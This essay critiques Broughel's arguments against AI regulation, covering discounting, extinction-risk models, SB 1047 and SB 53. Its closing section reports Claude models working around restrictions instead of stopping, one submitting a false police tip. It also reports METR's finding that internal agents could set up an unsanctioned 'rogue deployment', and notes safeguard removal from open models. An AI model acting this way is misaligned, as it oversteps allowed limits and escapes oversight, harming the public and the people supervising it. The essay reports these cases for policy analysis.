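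When the potential damage is large, a better technology can spread more slowly, because faster growth makes a disaster more damaging and makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay matters less by comparison. But Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth speeds up adoption when the damage is smaller than the technology's output.

They also argue that companies left alone would usually move too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. They propose taxing the use of the technology, ideally sector by sector, or temporarily banning it in the most dangerous sectors.

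Delay is expensive even on their assumptions. Their growth rates come from a 2023 forecast that AI and other automation could add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to annual American growth up to 2040. At the low end, starting a year late would leave a $30 trillion economy about $180 billion smaller each year. If every $108.5 million lost causes one death, that would mean about 1,700 deaths a year. This estimate combines two uncertain numbers, but it suggests that Broughel's argument is much stronger against rules that delay AI than against rules that require companies to file reports.

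### Broughel's objection to the Ramsey framework

Broughel attacked the paper that same month in a Forbes column. In the column's opening, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute reproduces in *AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics*, he presents the paper as an example of academic research lending credibility to predictions of an AI apocalypse, and compares this to the politicisation he sees in climate economics. He objects to the model's reliance on the Ramsey growth framework, which economists also use to estimate the social cost of carbon and which he says stands on "shaky scientific ground".

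The framework, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, gives a formula for the discount rate:

r = δ + ηg

Here δ is pure time preference, the extent to which people value wellbeing less just because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption is g, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If δ is 1 percent, η is 1.5 and g is 2 percent, the discount rate is 4 percent.

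In *The Unsettled Matter of Discounting the Future*, Broughel (2018) had already objected that this approach gives less weight to future people, partly because they will live later and partly because they will probably be richer. The second reason requires analysts to compare how much different people value a dollar. He thinks they cannot do this, since a rich miser, for example, may want another dollar more than a poor monk does.

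Broughel proposed a social discount rate of zero, so that everyone's consumption counts equally whenever they live. At the Ramsey rate of 3.5 percent that he uses as an illustration, a hundred lives saved thirty years from now and valued at $2 billion count for only about $710 million today, instead of the full $2 billion at a zero rate. He would still discount money, at perhaps 4 percent, because people can invest it. A year earlier he had recommended a much higher rate, about 7 percent, for government analysis. In both papers, however, he wanted analysts to count the growth that private investment would have produced.

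Broughel's ethical objection to discounting future people is respectable, but it does little to weaken Acemoglu and Lensman's argument. They assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone, rich or poor, which makes η zero. This removes the part of the formula that compares rich and poor, leaving only pure time preference. Broughel's 2018 proposal makes the same assumption about the value of a dollar.

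A lower discount rate also strengthens the case for delay in their model, because a planner who cares more about the future worries more about permanent damage. In the slower-growth example, lowering the rate from 4 percent to 3 percent, with everything else the same, postpones full adoption from about 43 years to about 61. The model cannot use Broughel's discount rate of zero, because the benefits of a growing technology would then add up to infinity.

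Other critics raised stronger objections. Marginal Revolution's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a blog post that welcomed the paper, notes that early adoption may help people learn about a technology, that rival countries may be less careful, and that a regulator could make matters worse by pushing development somewhere harder to monitor. The point about learning is the most damaging, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, finds that if people learn about harms by using AI, this generally favours faster adoption. This finding supports Broughel's case better than his argument about Ramsey does, at least for harms that society can survive and correct.

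### Jones on growth and the risk of extinction

Acemoglu and Lensman measure everything in output. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Jones also accounts for human survival, and asks how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept for much faster growth.

He compares an economy growing at 2 percent with one in which AI raises growth to 10 percent. How much risk to their lives people should accept for the faster growth depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If doubling someone's consumption halves the value of another dollar, people should accept a risk of up to about 35 percent. If doubling it cuts that value to a quarter, the limit falls to 4.9 percent. Americans are already rich enough that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, so on the second assumption they have little reason to risk their lives for more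 goods.

The exception is AI that also keeps people alive, because longer lives don't lose value the way extra consumption does. If AI halved the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9 percent to 29 percent.

Jones also discounts future wellbeing, so Broughel's ethical objection applies to him. But weighting the future more heavily can raise or lower the risk Jones finds acceptable, depending on how AI affects mortality. He considers an extreme case in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite. When he cuts the discount rate to near zero, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent if AI leaves mortality unchanged, but rises from 30 percent to 91 percent if AI halves mortality.

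Broughel's own alternative, proposed in 2018, treats every extra dollar as equally valuable, however rich people become. Jones shows that under this assumption people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, a result he finds unappealing.

The mortality result is probably the best support for Broughel's view that delay can kill, although Jones chose the halved death rate as an illustration, not a forecast. Jones also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, which he says may be the best course. By his numbers, if AI would halve mortality, each year of delay would lead to the deaths of roughly 0.5 percent of the population. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about half a percentage point.

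## Existential risk, malicious actors and California's SB 1047

Jones's calculation depends on the probability that AI will cause extinction and on how much a policy would lower it. Broughel distrusts such calculations because almost any cost can look worthwhile for a small chance of saving humanity. For existential risks, he recommends a separate procedure adapted from Fred Smith's 1997 essay on the Kyoto climate treaty.

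### The Kyoto procedure

Policymakers who follow the procedure first ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of activities, is feasible and, if so, when it could arrive. They then judge whether the risk is existential, moderate or benign. To call it existential, they must show that widespread and irreversible harm could occur and would be relatively likely under certain conditions. Finally, they ask whether policy could achieve the desired outcome, and at what cost.

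They choose only then between two strategies, which Smith described as forms of insurance: prevention, which meets a risk with top-down rules such as bans, licences and surveillance, and resilience, which relies on markets and growing wealth to cope with risks as they appear. In *Testimony before the Subcommittee on Energy and Environment*, Smith illustrated resilience with tropical storms. Florida and Bangladesh face similar storms, but far fewer people die in Florida because Americans have early warnings, cars to leave in and money to rebuild.

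In his Competitive Enterprise Institute paper, Broughel sorts the possible answers into eight outcomes:

| Is AGI feasible? | Nature of the risk | Can policy achieve the desired outcome? | Best strategy, according to Broughel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not applicable | Not applicable | Resilience |
| Yes | Existential | No | Resilience |
| Yes | Existential | Yes, at high cost | Either |
| Yes | Existential | Yes, at low cost | Either |
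| Yes | Moderate | No | Resilience |
| Yes | Moderate | Yes, at high cost | Either |
| Yes | Moderate | Yes, at low cost | Either |
| Yes | Benign | No policy needed | Resilience |

Resilience wins four outcomes, four are open, and prevention alone wins none. Broughel infers that resilience "should be the default".

The inference is weak. In two of the four wins, AGI is impossible or harmless, so there is nothing to prevent. In the other two, no policy can achieve the desired outcome, so prevention fails by definition. Resilience may not help in those cases either. Florida recovers from hurricanes because most Floridians survive them, but wealth can't help humanity recover from extinction.

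One of the open outcomes also looks misclassified. If a policy would avert an existential catastrophe at low cost, it should be preferred unless markets would avert the catastrophe just as cheaply. Broughel urges caution because preventive rules can backfire, but a policy that backfired would not have achieved the desired outcome.

Counting outcomes also leaves out their probabilities and stakes. Suppose the four outcomes that favour resilience have a combined probability of 95 percent, and the one in which the risk is existential and cheap to prevent has a probability of 1 percent. In the remaining three, the strategies do equally well. In the 1 percent case, AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing all eight billion people unless governments have adopted a $500 billion safety programme. At Broughel and Viscusi's midpoint of $108.5 million per death, the programme would cause about 4,600 deaths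 by making people poorer, but on average it would save 8 million lives. Prevention is therefore far better on average, even though there is a 95 percent chance that resilience would turn out better.

Different invented numbers would reverse the result. If the programme also raised the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points, perhaps by letting a reckless developer take the lead, it would cause 16 million deaths on average and prevent only 8 million. Broughel's count includes neither probability.

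Smith's method was better than Broughel's. Smith told Congress to estimate the probability that the warming hypothesis was true, the cost of ignoring a real danger and the cost of acting on a false one, and then compare the expected costs. If the evidence was poor, Congress could also wait, depending on the cost of delay. Broughel keeps Smith's warning about the two kinds of error and says policymakers must weigh the risks of each strategy, but he bases his default on the count.

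Smith's own use of the method gives reason for caution, though. In 1997 he thought it "highly likely" that people were not significantly affecting the climate. Broughel acknowledges that scientists now tend to agree that the planet is warming, but doesn't discuss what this implies for the essay he adapts. He adds, citing a 2013 blog post, that the United States roughly met its Kyoto target without joining the treaty. The target was 7 percent below the 1990 level of emissions, but the Environmental Protection Agency's figures put American emissions in 2012 nearly 5 percent above that level.

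### Liberty, wealth and rules that backfire

Broughel has better arguments for resilience than the count. When prevention is infeasible, or costs about the same as resilience, he would leave people alone out of respect for their rights. He objects to global surveillance of AI development, an idea he attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, partly for the same reason and partly because a worldwide totalitarian regime would itself be an existential threat to civilisation.

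Broughel also argues that prevention usually makes society poorer, while a richer society can deal with many dangers, including some that nobody foresaw. This is convincing for cyberattacks or a new pathogen, where money buys better software or faster vaccines, but less so for an AI system that escapes human control, because the same technical progress might produce both the wealth and the danger.

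Broughel's most important argument is that trying to prevent an existential risk can increase it. A pause or ban restrains careful firms, while rogue states, terrorists and hackers carry on. He accepts that society may have only one chance to respond well to such a risk, which seems to favour strict rules, but a rule that put those groups ahead could waste that chance.

### Pascal's mugging

In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, a stranger demands your wallet and promises a huge reward in return. You hardly believe him, but if the reward is large enough, an expected-value calculation favours handing it over. Broughel sees the same trick in the argument that any cost is worth bearing to reduce even a remote chance of extinction. He would set aside the cost-benefit calculation and demand evidence that the problem exists and that the solution would work. If advocates can supply both, he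 accepts that there may be good reasons to spend heavily.

The usual reply is that the estimated risk isn't tiny, since many people who work on AI safety put the probability of extinction at 10 percent or more. According to *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, people routinely insure against or try to prevent one-in-a-million risks, so risks at least that large shouldn't raise worries about Pascal's mugging. The hypothetical $500 billion programme would break even if it lowered the probability of extinction by about one in 1.7 million, which is not far below the risks people already insure against.

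But the case for acting on a high risk also depends on how far the action would change it, as Thornley (2026) explains in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. He imagines that God will flip a coin to send everyone to heaven or hell, and that a stranger offers to guarantee heaven in exchange for a wallet. The chance of hell is 50 percent, but the offer is still a mugging because the stranger almost certainly can't influence the coin. Thornley thinks individuals do have a good enough chance of making a difference to AI, since only a few acquaintances separate them from presidents and the heads of AI companies.

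A legislature has much more influence over AI companies than one person has, so passing an AI law is rarely a sacrifice made for a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe. But a law's advocates still have to show that it would lower the risk. Broughel is therefore right to demand evidence that a solution works, even if the danger is large, and this demand became his main objection to SB 1047.

### The exception for likely and irreversible harms

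Broughel thinks advocates of strict AI restrictions are "on the firmest ground" when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. His example is software that makes dangerous pathogens easy to produce. In 2024 he described a narrower exception for "clear and imminent existential threats", citing limits on public access to enriched uranium and a ban on the everyday sale of grenade launchers.

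These examples imply a looser standard than Broughel's conditions. A grenade launcher cannot threaten humanity's existence. Governments restrict enriched uranium, although no terrorist has ever built a nuclear bomb, because the harm would be so great that even a small probability justifies the restriction. By the same reasoning, a regulator would have to prove only that pathogen software made an attack substantially easier, not that someone was likely to misuse it.

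Broughel also doesn't say how probable "fairly likely" is, or over what period. The period matters because a 5 percent yearly chance of an engineered pandemic amounts to about a 64 percent chance of at least one over twenty years.

### Malicious actors

Broughel worries more about deliberate misuse than about AI escaping control. In *How Regulating AI Could Empower Bad Actors*, a Forbes column from June 2023, he argued that companies such as Microsoft and Google have the resources, expertise and reputational incentive to develop AI safely, and that rules holding them back would leave the technology to others, such as the Chinese government or developers working secretly inside the United States. In *Why Corporate Regulation Cannot Safeguard Against AI Existential Risks* (2024), he complained that people focus on "Terminator scenarios" and neglect the more pressing threat from bad actors.

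The argument is plausible for a foreign government, which can pay for its own models and ignore American law. It is weaker for terrorists and criminals, few of whom could secretly raise the $100 million or more that the largest models cost to train. They are more likely to steal, rent or download a model that a known company built. Rules on known companies then matter a great deal, because they affect what terrorists and criminals can get.

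This is also in tension with Broughel's support for open-source AI. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a committed person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 to reduce catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models. Broughel reviewed the bill for Forbes in June 2024, after the California Senate passed it but before the final amendments. He praised Wiener's concern for humanity but argued that the bill would do little about unintended consequences or intentional misuse.

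Broughel said the science of aligning AI with human values is undeveloped, so even rigorous safety assessments could miss unintended dangers. He thought the bill's shutdown switch and incident reports made the most sense, but warned that hackers might exploit the switch on an AI system running the electricity grid. He argued that terrorists seeking to misuse AI would not comply with the bill and that many were outside California's jurisdiction. He preferred federal action, including more safety research in military and intelligence agencies, specialised forces to monitor AI threats, and cooperation with allies.

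His point about assessments shows that the bill was not enough, but a test that misses some dangers may still catch others. His point about terrorists fits the final bill poorly. That version covered models that met a computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, and modified versions that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, lists what their developers would have had to do:

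- take reasonable care to avoid causing or enabling critical harms, such as mass casualties or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- publish a redacted safety and security protocol and review it every year
- protect their models from unauthorised access and misuse
- keep the ability to shut down models under their control
- assess whether a model could enable a critical harm before using or releasing it, and add safeguards
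- hire an outside auditor every year

Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to check who their customers were.

Broughel wrote that SB 1047 did "almost nothing" about intentional misuse. But the bill placed its duties on the companies whose models a terrorist might want to use, so it could work even if the terrorist ignored the law. Those duties were also similar to Broughel's own exception for pathogen software. The dispute was about whether the harm was likely enough to justify them. Anthropic, which would have had to comply, expected that serious misuse could become possible within perhaps one to three years. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, objected that the risks were hypothetical.

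The amendments addressed some of the critics' complaints. Earlier versions let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. Under the final bill, as Brookings explains, the attorney general could sue only once a critical harm was imminent or had occurred. Legislators also replaced the planned regulatory division with a smaller board and removed the threat of perjury charges. These changes made the bill less burdensome but also less useful against disasters that happen quickly.

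The deep-learning pioneer Bengio (2024) called the bill a light touch in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an article that Wiener's office helped arrange. He argued that developers would assess their own risks, small companies were exempt, and the duties resembled voluntary commitments that leading firms had already made. Like Broughel, he preferred federal rules, but he considered Congress gridlocked. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, which somewhat weakens Broughel's suspicion that large companies want regulation to keep out rivals.

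Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The veto followed an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry, according to Brice (2024) in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. Newsom supported the bill's safety aims, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), but he objected in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

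### SB 53

California adopted a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It has no shutdown or audit requirements like SB 1047's. Posner notes that neither California's law nor New York's lets regulators pause a model's deployment or require safeguards.

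Broughel would probably find SB 53 easier to accept, since he prefers disclosure to more intrusive rules. The bill keeps the incident reports he considered sensible but drops the shutdown switch. However, if a company disclosed that its new model could help users make a pathogen, California could not use SB 53 to stop the release, even though Broughel would allow strict rules for that kind of risk.

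### The evidence from 2026

In October 2023 Broughel wrote that AGI was "still some way off". He presumed that early signs would precede a disaster, and he expected credible risks to become easier to recognise as AGI approached.

Broughel's view of the timing of AGI now looks outdated. In its November 2026 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. The estimate doesn't show when AGI will arrive, because much of the work people do is not well specified, but it suggests an earlier date than Broughel assumed.

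METR's work also shows how hard it can be for outsiders to see early signs of a problem. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data but redacted from the published assessment most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying its release could help other developers speed up. Legislators who must prove a problem before they act may therefore be unable to use some of the best evidence.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the agents these companies used internally were plausibly both able and motivated to set up a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents operating on its own without any human knowing. This makes loss of control less speculative than it was in 2023, though a minimal rogue deployment is still far from an existential catastrophe.

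Anthropic has since reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), that its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, the models worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, and Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

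These incidents support Broughel's presumption that early signs will appear. They fall outside his exception because the harm was neither devastating nor irreversible. But a company that needs two months to detect and report a false police tip might also be slow to notice something worse. Broughel never specified which signs would justify stricter rules, so a legislature following his advice could keep waiting for a clearer one.

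On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The rise meets Broughel's condition that a harm be likely, and supports his decision to take misuse seriously. But the attackers used cheap open models or illicitly resold access, not secret models of their own, so the evidence supports controls on access more than leaving known developers alone. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. For now this looks like a moderate risk in Broughel's terms, and resilience is a reasonable response for organisations that can afford good security.
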